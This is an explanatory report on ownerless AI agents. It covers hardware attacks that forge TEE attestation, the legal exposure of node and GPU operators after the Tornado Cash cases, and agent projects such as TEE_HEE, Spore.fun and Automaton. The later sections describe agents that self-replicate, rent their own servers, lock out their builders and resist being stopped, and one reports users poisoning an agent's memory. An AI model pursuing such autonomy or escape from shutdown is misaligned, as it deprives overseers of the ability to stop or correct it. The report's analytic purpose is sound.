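| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical access, about $1,000 and up to 45 minutes | Extracted a signing key and forged attestation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Physical access, under $1,000 and about 15 minutes | Extracted keys and forged Intel attestation |
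| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Brief physical access and $159 in parts | Read protected memory and forged attestation on TDX |
| Mior (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Read and changed protected memory, forged attestation |
| Skyfall (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Read data from protected virtual machines |

WireTap worked even though the memory was encrypted. SGX always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so the researchers could write known values and build a dictionary of their ciphertexts (Keysight, 2025). They used this dictionary to work out the processor's signing key. With that key, an attacker can sign a genuine-looking report for any program.

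The researchers tested this on blockchain networks. They joined Secret Network's test network with a forged report and received its master key, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual. Forged reports also gave them keys to private smart contract data on Phala and Secret, SecurityWeek reports. An attacker could also use the method to collect rewards dishonestly, according to The Hacker News (2025).

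In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended this to current servers, using second-hand equipment to build a setup that earlier research had estimated would cost around $170,000. They extracted keys from fully updated Intel machines and could break the protection of every program that relied on dstack. They also passed off an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, so a customer could have believed that a model was running on protected GPUs when it wasn't.

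*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes memory discard new data without the processor detecting it, so the processor reads the old data as if it were current. In TDX's default mode, the researchers used this to turn on a debugging feature in someone else's virtual machine, with a 50% chance of success per attempt. They could then copy the machine's memory and put everything back, leaving its attestation unchanged. TDX's stricter mode prevented this, but not a second attack in which a malicious virtual machine passed attestation as a trusted one.

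The Mior and Skyfall attacks don't require anyone to open the server. *Mior* (2026) describes how a host can interfere with the setup of an AMD machine so that important protections never start. *SKYFALL* shows how to recover data left in the processor's cache. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) reports another software attack, on the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys.

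An agent's attacker could be the owner of the machine it runs on, who already has physical access and controls the software. An owner who suspected that an agent held $10,000 would have a strong reason to attack it, and could reuse the equipment on the next customer. The attacks take skill, but De Meulemeester and colleagues have published their board designs and code.

### How the chip makers and networks responded

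Intel and AMD both consider interposer attacks outside the scope of what their TEEs protect against. Updates can fix many software attacks, but Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change how current processors encrypt memory, so these machines will stay vulnerable as long as they are in use.

Secret Network stopped accepting new nodes, made a list of trusted ones and replaced its master key. It had needed a similar freeze in October 2022, after an earlier SGX flaw put the same kind of key at risk. For its next version, it planned to admit machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud automatically and others only after a vote.

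Phala (2025) responded to TEE.fail by saying its customers were safe because its servers were in guarded data centres, including some belonging to the hosting company OVH. It promised a way to check that programs ran only on approved processors, and to revoke approval of any processor that someone had moved. Phala, Secret and other projects also started Proof of Cloud, a group whose members verify where each other's machines are. At the group's first ceremony, members checked five machines at OVH and Leaseweb, another hosting company, according to zkVerify (2025).

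These checks address a gap in attestation, which identifies the software but not who has the machine. The gap also affects customers connecting to a TEE over the internet. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection, and none stopped an attacker from redirecting the customer to a compromised machine. An agent's copies could send secrets to the wrong computer in the same way.

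Hosting companies have begun to confirm which machines are theirs. Flashbots, which develops blockchain software, reports that Google now has a public registry where anyone can check whether a processor is Google's. Intel has designed a similar system that any hosting company could use, but the tools weren't ready when the Ritual engineer reviewed it.

Such checks make theft harder by making the networks less open. The Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response either already restricted its operators in some way or began to, and concluded that "everyone moved to permissioned". Secret's service for renting protected virtual machines went further. Secret Network says the company runs all the servers itself.

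An agent on an approved machine would be safer from thieves but easier for the authorities to reach. The FBI reached Freedom Hosting's server through OVH, one of the companies that Phala uses.

The agent would face the same choice when it moved. Phala's *Device Management* explains that a program's keys can be limited to a list of machines. A short list keeps out an attacker with a forged report from an unlisted machine, but the agent can't move to a new machine unless whoever controls its contract adds that machine to the list. The contract can instead allow any device, which makes moving easy but lets many more people try to obtain the keys with a forged report.

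### What the chip makers can do

Phala's key service accepts a report from a TDX machine only if the report's signature traces back to Intel. If Intel stopped trusting a processor, programs starting on it would get no keys. *SGX.fail* describes how Intel restores trust after a break-in, which involves both updates and new attestation. NVIDIA runs a service that shows whether a GPU's drivers or firmware have lost approval because of a flaw.

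Intel could act against a single agent only if it knew which processor the agent was running on. Phala's public contracts might help identify it, because their device lists contain identifiers derived from the processor's ID. A company with a list of those IDs could probably find the match. Withdrawing trust from the processor would also affect other customers using it, and a program that was already running might not be affected until its next attestation.

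Intel can also stop making the technology. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX after its next generation of server processors but will support existing machines into the early 2030s. An agent that depended on SGX would eventually have to adapt its program to TDX or another system, or have somebody else do it.

It is less certain whether a chip maker could help the authorities look inside. Hu and Rong write that manufacturers can't remotely access the TEEs they design. The Ritual engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep copies of the secret keys in each processor, and that a government could demand them. Both could be true, because a copy of a processor's keys could help someone impersonate it without giving them remote access to its memory. But the engineer calls his idea speculative, and his example, the US national security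 letter, is used to demand records, which may not include a chip maker's secret keys.

### Privacy and the power to look inside

Police could have an agent's machine switched off without breaking its TEE, but they would need to see inside the TEE to find the agent's other copies, take control of its wallet or learn what it had done. Switching the machine off first would make this harder, because the contents of its memory would be lost.

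An attack like DDRop could solve this problem for them. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access demanded by police or governments, dishonest technicians, and tampering during delivery among the ways somebody might get to the hardware. The same equipment would let a technician copy patients' records, and the patients might never find out.

The harm to other users depends partly on how a network arranges its keys. Secret Network's nodes share one master key, so a search of a single machine could expose everyone's private data. If someone had stolen that key in 2022, they could have read every private transaction since the chain began, according to *How Stuff Gets eXposed*. In dstack, each program has its own keys, so investigators could in principle decrypt one agent's data without exposing other programs' data, as long as they didn't obtain the root key.

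Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, doesn't think TEEs should be expected to keep out a determined host. The Ritual engineer quotes her as saying they are meant to make forced disclosure "technically too expensive". The parts now cost $159, so the main obstacle is getting to the machine unnoticed. This may be difficult in a guarded data centre, but the owner of a server at home can do it at any time.

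Better memory encryption would protect both lawful users and ownerless agents. Police would lose a way to trace an agent's copies and recover its money, but hosts could still switch off its machines, and the key service could still refuse to supply keys to new ones. Keeping TEEs weak is therefore a poor way to preserve the power to stop an agent, since it puts everyone else's data at risk and hosts can stop the agent even if TEEs are strong.

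## Legal exposure of people who run nodes, from Tor exits to Tornado Cash

A node operator can switch off an agent without being able to see what it is doing, so the police or the agent's victims may ask why the operator left it running. The operator's legal position depends largely on whether a court treats them as a conduit that only passed data along, a host that stored data or ran a program for a customer, or an accomplice who knowingly helped with a crime. Lawmakers wrote most of the rules for these categories with ordinary internet companies in mind, which can usually find and delete what a customer has stored, while many node operators can't.

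### What an operator has to know

Under US federal law, an accomplice must do something that helps a crime and intend to help it succeed. Providing a service that a criminal happens to use isn't enough. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by failing to remove the Islamic State's accounts, since the group had used the same service as everyone else. But operators can't protect themselves by choosing not to know about a crime. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly likely and deliberately avoided confirming it.

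Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act blocks most US civil lawsuits that would treat an online service as the publisher of its users' content, but it doesn't limit federal criminal law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects conduits and hosts from paying damages for their users' copyright infringement. To qualify, a host must register a contact for complaints and remove infringing material it learns about, which would be hard for an anonymous node operator.

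The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to all such services since February 2024, sorts them into three tiers.

| Tier | What the service does | When it is protected | Likely examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere conduit | Passes on users' data | It doesn't start the transmission, choose the recipient or change the data | Tor and I2P relays |
| Caching | Keeps temporary copies to speed up later delivery | It removes a copy after learning that the original is gone or that a court has ordered its removal | An IPFS gateway's temporary copies |
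| Hosting | Stores data for a customer | It doesn't know of anything illegal, or acts quickly once it does | Pinning services, Filecoin providers, rented servers |

Freenet doesn't fit this scheme well. Its nodes keep temporary copies, as a cache does, but there is no original to take down.

The Act shields hosts from liability that national law might otherwise impose, and creates no liability of its own for what they host. It also bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they carry. Anyone may send a host a complaint. If a careful host could tell from the complaint, without a detailed legal analysis, that something was illegal, the host is treated as knowing about it and loses its protection if it does nothing. The Act covers services that people normally provide for payment, so it isn't clear that an unpaid volunteer with a Tor relay could rely on it.

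### Searches and trials of Tor relay operators

Exit relays pass traffic from Tor to the ordinary internet, so a website receives the relay's IP address instead of the user's. Police who trace a crime to that address find the relay's operator first.

In November 2012, Austrian police searched the home of William Weber, who ran exit relays in Graz, because child abuse images had passed through one of them. In 2014 a court convicted him as an accomplice and gave him a three-month suspended sentence. According to Weber, the prosecution used chat messages in which he had recommended Tor for hosting such material, and he couldn't afford to appeal. His conviction is a weak precedent against other operators because the messages were evidence of what he wanted people to do with his relays.

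Dmitry Bogatov, a mathematics teacher in Moscow, ran a Tor exit relay at home. In April 2017, Russian police arrested him over forum posts that called for violence at a protest, and investigators charged him with inciting terrorism and attempting to organize riots. The posts had come from his IP address, but the same forum user kept posting while Bogatov was in jail. He spent more than three months in detention and then several months under house arrest before investigators dropped the case in May 2018.

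Relay operators in Germany have mostly faced searches and seizures rather than convictions. Police seized several Tor servers in 2006 during a child abuse investigation. In 2018 they searched the homes of board members of Zwiebelfreunde, an association that supports Tor relays, for information about a blog's email account. A Munich court later ruled those searches unlawful. In 2024 police searched the premises of another relay association, Artikel 5, whose members then debated whether to keep running exits.

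The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has long said it knows of nobody who has been sued or prosecuted in the United States just for running a Tor relay.

There seems to be no public record of a Filecoin, Arweave or Akash provider being prosecuted over a customer's files or programs. The American Freenet cases concerned people who requested abuse files, not those whose disks held blocks of those files. The lack of prosecutions may mean that the law protects such operators, or that prosecutors haven't yet had a reason to test whether it does.

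### Sanctions on code that nobody could change

The fullest test of how the law treats software that nobody can stop involves Tornado Cash, a group of smart contracts on Ethereum that hide where money came from. Willett (2024) explains how it works in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a US appeals court opinion. A user sends a fixed amount, such as 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), to a contract called a pool and receives a secret key. Whoever has the key can withdraw the same amount to a different wallet. If five people have each deposited 100 ether, someone watching the blockchain has a one-in-five chance of guessing whose money a withdrawal is, and each new depositor lowers those odds.

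Tornado Cash's developers, who included Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov, put the first contracts on Ethereum in 2019 and could initially change the pools. In 2020 they held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that permanently removed everyone's control over at least 20 contracts. They kept other parts adjustable, including a register of relayers, who are third parties that pay a user's transaction fee so that the fee doesn't reveal who is withdrawing.

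On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash's website and 37 of its contracts because North Korean hackers had used them to launder stolen money. Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* calls this the first time the department had sanctioned a decentralized blockchain protocol. Americans could no longer legally use Tornado Cash. GitHub took down the project's code, and Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, froze the USDC in the sanctioned contracts.

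The pools kept running, and Willett notes that even the North Koreans could still withdraw their money. The sanctions may have caused more trouble for people who obeyed them. Anyone can send cryptocurrency to a stranger without the stranger's consent, so a user could break the rules by unknowingly receiving money from Tornado Cash.

Six users sued, including a man who had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. They lost in the trial court but won on appeal on November 26, 2024. The law allows the government to block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest, and the appeals court held that the pools weren't property because nobody could own them. No one had an owner's usual power to keep others from using them.

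The Treasury also argued that the pools were contracts or services, which its own definition of property includes. The court answered that a contract needs two parties, and a pool has nobody on the other side. It also called the pools tools for providing a service rather than services themselves, because running them takes no human effort. The trial court had compared Tornado Cash to a vending machine, but the developers couldn't shut down the pools the way an owner can unplug a vending machine.

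The ruling covers only contracts that nobody can change. The court noted that the developers could disconnect those that can be changed, and it left open whether the government could sanction Tornado Cash as an organization. It also suggested that Congress might update the 1977 law.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* attributes this to the ruling, but the Treasury said it was using its discretion, according to Steptoe. The users feared that the Treasury would avoid a final judgment and reimpose the sanctions later. In April, a Texas judge permanently barred the department from enforcing them, as Keely (2025) reports in *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions*. One of the founders stayed on the list as an individual.

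### The prosecutions of Alexey Pertsev and Roman Storm

Dutch police had arrested Pertsev in August 2022, within days of the sanctions. In May 2024 a court sentenced him to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. By its count, people had used Tornado Cash to launder at least $1.2 billion from 36 thefts. Almost $450 million of that came from the $625 million theft from the online game Axie Infinity.

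Pertsev said that he had wanted to give people privacy and that the technology made it impossible for him to prevent abuse. Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), the court's own summary, reports that the court rejected both arguments. It held that the software did what its founders had designed it to do, and that if Pertsev had wanted the power to act against abuse, "he should have built it in". The court also found that he had kept developing the software while knowing about the laundering, because he had discussed thefts in chat groups and had told victims and investigators that he could do nothing for them.

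Under this reasoning, if someone released an agent and deliberately gave up the power to stop it, giving up control would count as part of the offence rather than as a defence. Bijzonder Strafrecht's *Kritiek op vonnis in de Tornado Cash-zaak* reports a Dutch law firm's objection that the court didn't adequately address how specific Pertsev's knowledge had to be, or whether he had it at the time of the acts in question. The timing matters because a developer who learns of a theft after publishing unchangeable code can't take the code back.

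Pertsev appealed. He left custody in February 2025 to await the hearing, and his lawyer said that Tornado Cash's decentralized nature should overturn the conviction (DL News, *Alexey Pertsev's lawyer says 'decentralised nature' of Tornado Cash should reverse his conviction*). The DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for cryptocurrency developers, later reported that the appeal court had not yet announced a date.

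Storm went on trial in New York in July 2025. On August 6, the jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business (one that moves money for customers). Prosecutors said the business had moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds. The jury couldn't agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions (Mayer Brown, *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict*, 2025).

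Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to overturn the conviction. According to the DeFi Education Fund, his lawyers argue that failing to stop a crime isn't the same as agreeing to help with it. At a hearing on April 9, 2026, much of the argument was about whether he should have blocked transactions or taken Tornado Cash down once he knew of the abuse (Crowdfund Insider's *Tornado Cash Dev Roman Storm's Case Raises Technical and Ethical Questions* (2026)). He couldn't have stopped the pools by then, so the question matters most for the parts that people still ran or could change, such as the website and the relayer register.

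Storm's lawyers also cited a recent Supreme Court ruling about the internet provider Cox. Prosecutors replied that the ruling didn't apply because Storm and Tornado Cash had taken no meaningful steps to limit illegal use (The Block, *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges*, 2026). On August 25, 2026, with the request for acquittal still undecided, Failla moved the retrial on the two remaining charges to April 26, 2027 (The Block, *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027*, 2026).

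The US government has pursued this case while promising to be less aggressive. In April 2025 the Justice Department issued a memo ending what it called "regulation by prosecution" of digital assets, but the memo still supported charging people who use those assets to commit other crimes, as the law firm Foley & Lardner notes. In February 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to protect developers from prosecution over their code.

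US prosecutors have had more success when they could identify people running a service. The chief executive and chief technology officer of Samourai Wallet, another mixer, pleaded guilty in 2025 (IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service plead guilty* (2025)). In September 2026, an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, the operator of Bitcoin Fog. The appeal was partly about whether the evidence reliably linked him to the mixer, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

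Prosecuting developers can discourage others from building similar software and can stop work on the parts that need maintenance. Losing the website also puts off users who can't use the contracts directly, which may hurt a mixer badly because it hides money well only if many people use it. Losing the website would hardly affect an agent that read and wrote to the blockchain itself, and if the agent's creator had died or disappeared, there would be nobody to prosecute.

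### When a GPU provider receives a complaint

An agent's processors are much easier to stop than a Tornado Cash pool, because each machine has an owner who can unplug it. A GPU provider therefore couldn't use Pertsev's defence that stopping the abuse was technically impossible.

Suppose a provider in the Netherlands rents out a server through a blockchain marketplace to an ownerless agent that has started breaking into other companies' computers. Before anyone complains, the provider doesn't know about the break-ins and faces little legal risk under EU or US law.

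If a provider receives an email claiming that an ownerless agent is running on its server, it may well want to investigate, but the email alone probably doesn't count as knowledge of anything illegal. No general rule in the EU or the United States makes it a crime for a program to have no owner, and the agent could be doing lawful freelance work.

A second email includes logs that show attacks coming from the server's IP address at particular times. If these match the provider's own network records, the provider has specific evidence of a crime and an easy way to stop it. The EU's Digital Services Act shields hosts from liability for information they store for customers, but a Dutch provider that did nothing could lose that protection. The protection may not apply at all, because a court might decide that a running program's attacks on other computers are not stored information.

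An American provider has no general duty to cut off a customer after a complaint, but each day it kept serving the agent would make it harder to claim that it was just treating the agent like any other customer. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the provider intended to help the attacks. Accepting extra money to ignore complaints would be strong evidence of that intent, while taking two days to read an email would be very weak evidence.

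Running the agent in a TEE changes the provider's position only partly. The provider can't look inside to check the complaint, but it can still compare the logs with its network traffic and switch the machine off. Encryption helps it show that it didn't know about a crime beforehand, but is a much weaker excuse after a detailed complaint. Offering TEEs isn't willful blindness in itself, because hospitals and banks have good reasons to want them. A provider would be in a much worse position if it had received many credible complaints about one customer and moved that customer into a TEE to avoid learning more.

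Some complaints will describe harm that leaves no trace on the network, such as a fraud planned inside the TEE and carried out through other companies' websites. The provider would have to trust the person complaining or wait for a court order. It would probably evict the agent, since losing one customer costs far less than defending a criminal case. Rivals could exploit this with false complaints about a lawful agent, which might have nobody to respond on its behalf.

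Sanctions work differently, because the Treasury can fine an American company for dealing with a sanctioned person even if the company didn't know it was doing so. An ownerless agent might be hard to sanction, though. Its money can be owned, unlike a Tornado Cash pool, but the government would also have to show that a foreign person or country had an interest in that money. The government could still sanction the person who launched the agent, if it could identify them.

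### Rules for identifying cloud customers

Complaints reach a provider only after somebody has noticed the agent. Governments could instead require providers to identify customers before renting them a machine, as banks must do before opening an account.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and of the people who ultimately owned or controlled those customers. An ownerless agent could not have named such a person. The proposal grew out of an order that President Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind American servers, and a 2023 order by President Biden added requirements for training large AI models. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left his own in place. As of 2025, the department had not adopted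 the rule.

India has gone further and, since 2022, has required data centres, cloud companies and sellers of virtual servers to keep records of their customers' verified names and addresses for at least five years. The same rule covers virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide their users' IP addresses, and several large VPN companies responded by removing their servers from the country. China requires real names for many online services. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to identify the businesses that sell through them, but it does not require hosting companies to identify the people who rent their servers.

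Identity rules would be hard to enforce on a marketplace where hobbyists rent out their GPUs. In some of these markets, the provider sees only the customer's blockchain account. A government could require the provider to collect a copy of the customer's passport, but an agent could pay someone to rent the machine for it. The requirement would still give investigators a person to question, but it would also leave many hobbyists with copies of strangers' passports, which thieves could steal.

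### How much to ask of operators

The best argument for protecting node operators is that most of them carry lawful traffic for strangers and can't distinguish it from criminal traffic. A volunteer who might go to jail for a message they couldn't read will probably stop running a relay, and journalists and dissidents would lose it along with the criminals. An operator can spend months in custody even if the case later collapses, as Bogatov did. The DeFi Education Fund warns that Storm's conviction would let the government prosecute any developer whose code others later misuse. This is probably an exaggeration, since prosecutors would still have to prove the elements of a crime, but a developer may not want to rely on that.

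The argument for imposing duties on people who run nodes is that someone has to be able to stop serious harm, and when an agent has no owner, the machine's owner may be the only person who can. In the Dutch case, victims of theft asked Tornado Cash's developers for help and got none. A GPU provider that ignored detailed evidence of an attack on a hospital would deserve less sympathy than a relay operator who had no such evidence, and the provider could help much more easily.

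A duty to act on specific evidence therefore seems much easier to justify than a duty to know in advance what every customer is doing. It usually wouldn't apply to Tor relay operators, because a user whose connection is blocked can switch to another relay. It would apply fully to a GPU provider, although evicting an agent with copies elsewhere would stop only that copy. Stopping the others would require separate evidence about each machine, and perhaps help from authorities in several countries.

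## AI agents placed on permissionless networks, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, several projects have released AI agents with their own money or social media accounts and presented them as free of human control. All of these agents still depended on people who could have switched them off or withheld something they needed.

Truth Terminal was the first of these agents to become famous. Andy Ayrey, an artist and AI researcher, launched the chatbot on the social network X in June 2024 as a performance art experiment. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) report in *Trustless Autonomy* that it asked the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen for money and received $50,000 in Bitcoin. Fans then created GOAT, a memecoin (a token that people buy mostly because of jokes and hype). GOAT's total value peaked at $1 billion, and the chatbot came to hold tokens worth millions.

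Truth Terminal probably had an owner in practice, Ayrey, even if he rarely interfered. Nous Research, an AI company that helped build a later agent, writes that a person had to post the chatbot's replies by hand or manage its passwords, and that Ayrey held the private key. Hu and colleagues instead describe Truth Terminal as managing its own account and wallet. Nous Research's version seems more likely, because Ayrey considered setting up a charitable trust to hold the chatbot's money, and he would probably have needed control of the money to do so.

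Three later projects tried to take that person out of the loop.

| | TEE_HEE (2024) | Spore.fun (2024) | Automaton (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | At an outside company | On Phala's protected machines | At outside companies, through Conway Cloud |
| Who holds the keys | The program, inside a TEE | Each agent, inside a TEE | The program, on a machine that its creator or Conway controls |
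| Who pays | Apparently its builders | People who buy the agent's token | Its creator at first, then any customers it finds |
| Who could stop it | Its builders, X or the model's supplier | Its developers or Phala, while X could cut off its audience | Conway or the model's supplier |

### How TEE_HEE's builders gave up an account

A developer who once knew a password can't prove that they have forgotten it. People from Nous Research, Teleport and Flashbots tried to solve this problem with TEE_HEE, an agent that posted on X every 30 minutes.

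The agent's program ran inside a TEE. It opened a browser and prompted the builders for the password to an email account. After checking that the account had no recovery options, it replaced the password with one generated inside the TEE. It then changed the X account's password the same way, linked that account to the email address, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.

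The TEE then immediately produced an attestation report containing the X account's username. Anyone could check the report against the published code to confirm that the program had taken over the account. The agent's Ethereum wallet was much easier to hand over, because the program could generate the private key inside the TEE and never reveal it.

This showed that the builders couldn't log in, but X could still suspend the account, and the email provider could presumably have reset the password. The model also ran outside the TEE. The program reached it through OpenRouter, which the builders had to trust to run the model faithfully. OpenRouter could have controlled what the agent posted by altering the model's answers, even without the password.

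The builders kept the experiment short by designing the program to print its passwords to a log seven days after launch, so that they could recover the account. Until then, they could "simply pull the power plug" on the one machine that ran it. Hu and colleagues describe the experiment as economically self-sustaining, but Nous Research describes only a wallet that could send and receive ether, with no source of income.

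### Births and deaths on Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and others at Phala launched Spore.fun on December 25, 2024, to see whether agents could support themselves and reproduce. Each new agent created a memecoin on Pump.fun, a token website, and promoted it on X. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create children with small random changes to its settings, such as how often it posted. If the coin missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent had to shut down. Phala hosted the agents on its own TEE servers, and the agents paid the rent with money their coins raised.

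In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the experiment from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced the coins on the blockchain and interviewed two of the developers. The original agent had 13 descendants, with two in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By May 18, 2025, all 13 were dead, while the original was still running with about $114,000 in its wallet.

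If the wallet's contents had kept their value, they would have paid for one H100 for about nine years at the Akash price of $34 a day, or for 24 H100s, the number needed for *Kimi K3*, for less than five months.

The agents that shut down may still have had money. The rules required an agent with a coin worth $100,000 to shut down, even though it might have been able to pay its rent for months. The shutdowns are therefore better evidence of how quickly speculators lose interest in a new coin than of whether an agent can cover its costs. The surviving agent's money came from people betting on its coin, so its survival didn't show that it could earn money from useful work.

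The agents also needed their developers' help to survive. Traders known as snipers watched the parents' public wallets and bought up each child's coin as soon as it appeared, leaving little for anyone else, which wiped out an early batch. The developers then had the parent launch seven coins at once and keep the one the snipers had affected least, but ordinary buyers of the other six complained. In a third version, the parent launched coins at random times, cancelled any with suspicious early trading, and announced a coin's address only when its trading looked natural.

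The developers had less control over what the agents learned from strangers. Adam and Eve, the two agents in the second generation, started with identical code. After two weeks of different conversations on X, Adam rejected a proposal to let people help design its children, while Eve welcomed it. Other users exploited the agents' memories. One developer told Hu and colleagues that people had spammed an agent with messages about "Betty's token" until it believed it owned the token.

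Hu and Rong claim in *Sovereign Agents* that even the developers couldn't stop these agents, but their earlier study, *Spore in the Wild*, reported that the developers had a kill switch and could use it on any agent at will. In the *Trustless Autonomy* interviews, a developer described an automatic version, in which the server stopped running an agent whose coin had been falling for two weeks. The earlier account is more convincing because it draws on interviews with the people who built the system.

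X could have stopped the agents from reaching the people who bought their coins. It requires a verified phone number for accounts that use its developer tools, and since April 2025 it has banned "inauthentic" accounts.

### Automaton and the company behind its servers

On February 17, 2026, the entrepreneur Sigil Wen announced on X that he had created the first AI able to pay its own way, improve itself and copy itself without human involvement, CryptoRank reported. According to Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's own description, a person starts the program, also called Automaton, with a name and a first instruction. The program then creates an Ethereum wallet and looks for paid work.

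As its money runs low, an Automaton switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks, and it stops when its balance reaches zero. It may find less work with a weaker model, so an agent that falls behind could find it hard to recover. A successful agent can rent another machine, fund a new wallet and start a child agent on that machine.

More than 18,000 agents registered within a few days of the launch, according to BestHub's *Automaton*. This shows a lot of interest, but not that the agents covered their own costs. Registration is part of the normal setup, so an agent could have registered and stopped running the same day. None of them seem to have documented earnings. Even a long-running Automaton might not be supporting itself, because its creator can add money through a command in the software.

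The agents can rent machines from Conway Cloud with stablecoins and without a human account, which makes the purchase permissionless in Hu and Long's sense. But one company runs the service, and Wen wrote that he had bought more servers for it himself. Conway also sells access to models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, whose developers could refuse to supply Conway. An Automaton that used only Conway's services could lose its machine, its model and its children's machines through one company's decision. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* cautioned in February that nobody had verified whether Conway Cloud worked at meaningful scale.

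In March 2026, the GPU marketplace io.net launched Agent Cloud, a service through which AI agents can rent GPUs. There seem to be no published figures on how many agents have done so or whose money they used.

### Buterin's objection to Automaton

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied to Wen's announcement with "Bro, this is wrong." According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*, he argued that the longer an AI acts without human feedback, the more likely it is to pursue the wrong goals. He thought today's systems already produce a lot of "slop" instead of solving useful problems, and that giving more capable ones this much independence could do serious damage. He also objected to calling such agents sovereign when they depend on centralized model companies.

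These objections conflict. If OpenAI or Anthropic supplies an agent's model, the agent is less independent, but that company can stop it. Running an open model on rented GPUs would address the objection about centralization but worsen the lack of human feedback.

In his project description, Wen complains that people have built minds that can think but "have not let them act for themselves". He published the code, invited others to improve it and warned that some things would break. The software logs every change an agent makes to itself, and the agent's creator can inspect the log. It also gives each agent and its children three laws they can't edit, the first of which requires them to accept death rather than harm a human.

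Developing the software in public lets outsiders find mistakes before many people rely on it. But anyone can also copy the code and delete the three laws before starting an agent. Even if the laws are kept, they are instructions to a model, which may misinterpret or fail to follow them.

Bankless cites no evidence that the agents had caused harm, and its writer wanted more such experiments in controlled settings. The technology executive Nader Dabit defended the project, arguing that people in cryptocurrency have often made progress by releasing something strange before anyone understood why it mattered. That argument supports a small experiment that can be stopped more strongly than it supports running thousands of agents without supervision.

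### Why people build these agents

For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people, mostly developers and founders, who had deployed decentralized agents. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. They also analyzed ten recorded talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 Ethereum conference. They found participants by emailing known developers and asking them for introductions, so the study is a good guide to what builders want but can't show how the public or the agents' customers feel.

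The main motive was distrust of people who control other people's money. One participant said that buyers trust an agent with its own private key because no human can suddenly sell off its tokens. Others wanted agents to carry out an organization's spending decisions without anyone taking a bribe or waking up at 3 a.m. to sign a payment. A TEE can help by showing that nobody has changed the program, but it can't show that the model will make good decisions.

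Participants disagreed about what counts as a decentralized agent. One pointed out that the models don't run on a blockchain and that most of the agents' interactions happen on centralized platforms.

The developers also worried about responsibility. One, whose team kept an agent running after someone else had launched a coin for it, thought the team was still legally responsible for whatever the agent did. Another said it was very hard to prove that an agent had shut down and would not start again somewhere else. A third developer's agents published material that their community objected to and nobody could delete.

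Some participants proposed human "counselors" who could veto risky actions, or a group that could freeze an agent. Hu and colleagues see a dilemma, because a kill switch restores the human control that the builders were trying to remove. But partial control is possible, and a group that can pause an agent but not spend its money would still protect investors from theft.

According to the paper, an agent can run forever if it keeps paying for computation. One of the study's participants was more cautious, saying that most of today's agents "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access".

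### Servers that rent their own replacements

To survive eviction, an agent would need to rent new servers by itself. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, September 2026) describes EternalSeedBox, software that does this with fixed rules instead of an AI model. A seedbox is a server that shares files over BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer network.

Each server shares openly licensed videos, holds a Bitcoin wallet and rents its machine from SporeStack, a company that accepts Bitcoin. Every 12 hours, it checks how many days of rent it can afford. If its lease has less than two days left, it sends its Bitcoin to the richest other server it can find and lets the lease run out. If the lease has less than 30 days left, it extends the lease. If it has enough Bitcoin to spare, it rents a child server, installs the software on it and sends it 40% of the remaining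 Bitcoin.

Suppose a parent can afford $R$ days of rent in total, including 30 it has already paid for. It spends 30 days' rent on the child's server and gives away 40% of the remaining $R-60$ days' worth of Bitcoin. Ignoring fees, it keeps

$$R-30-0.4(R-60)=0.6R-6$$

days. The first server must keep at least 90 days, so it has a child only if it starts with 160 or more. Its descendants inherit a slightly different limit, between 81 and 114 days, which makes some more cautious than others.

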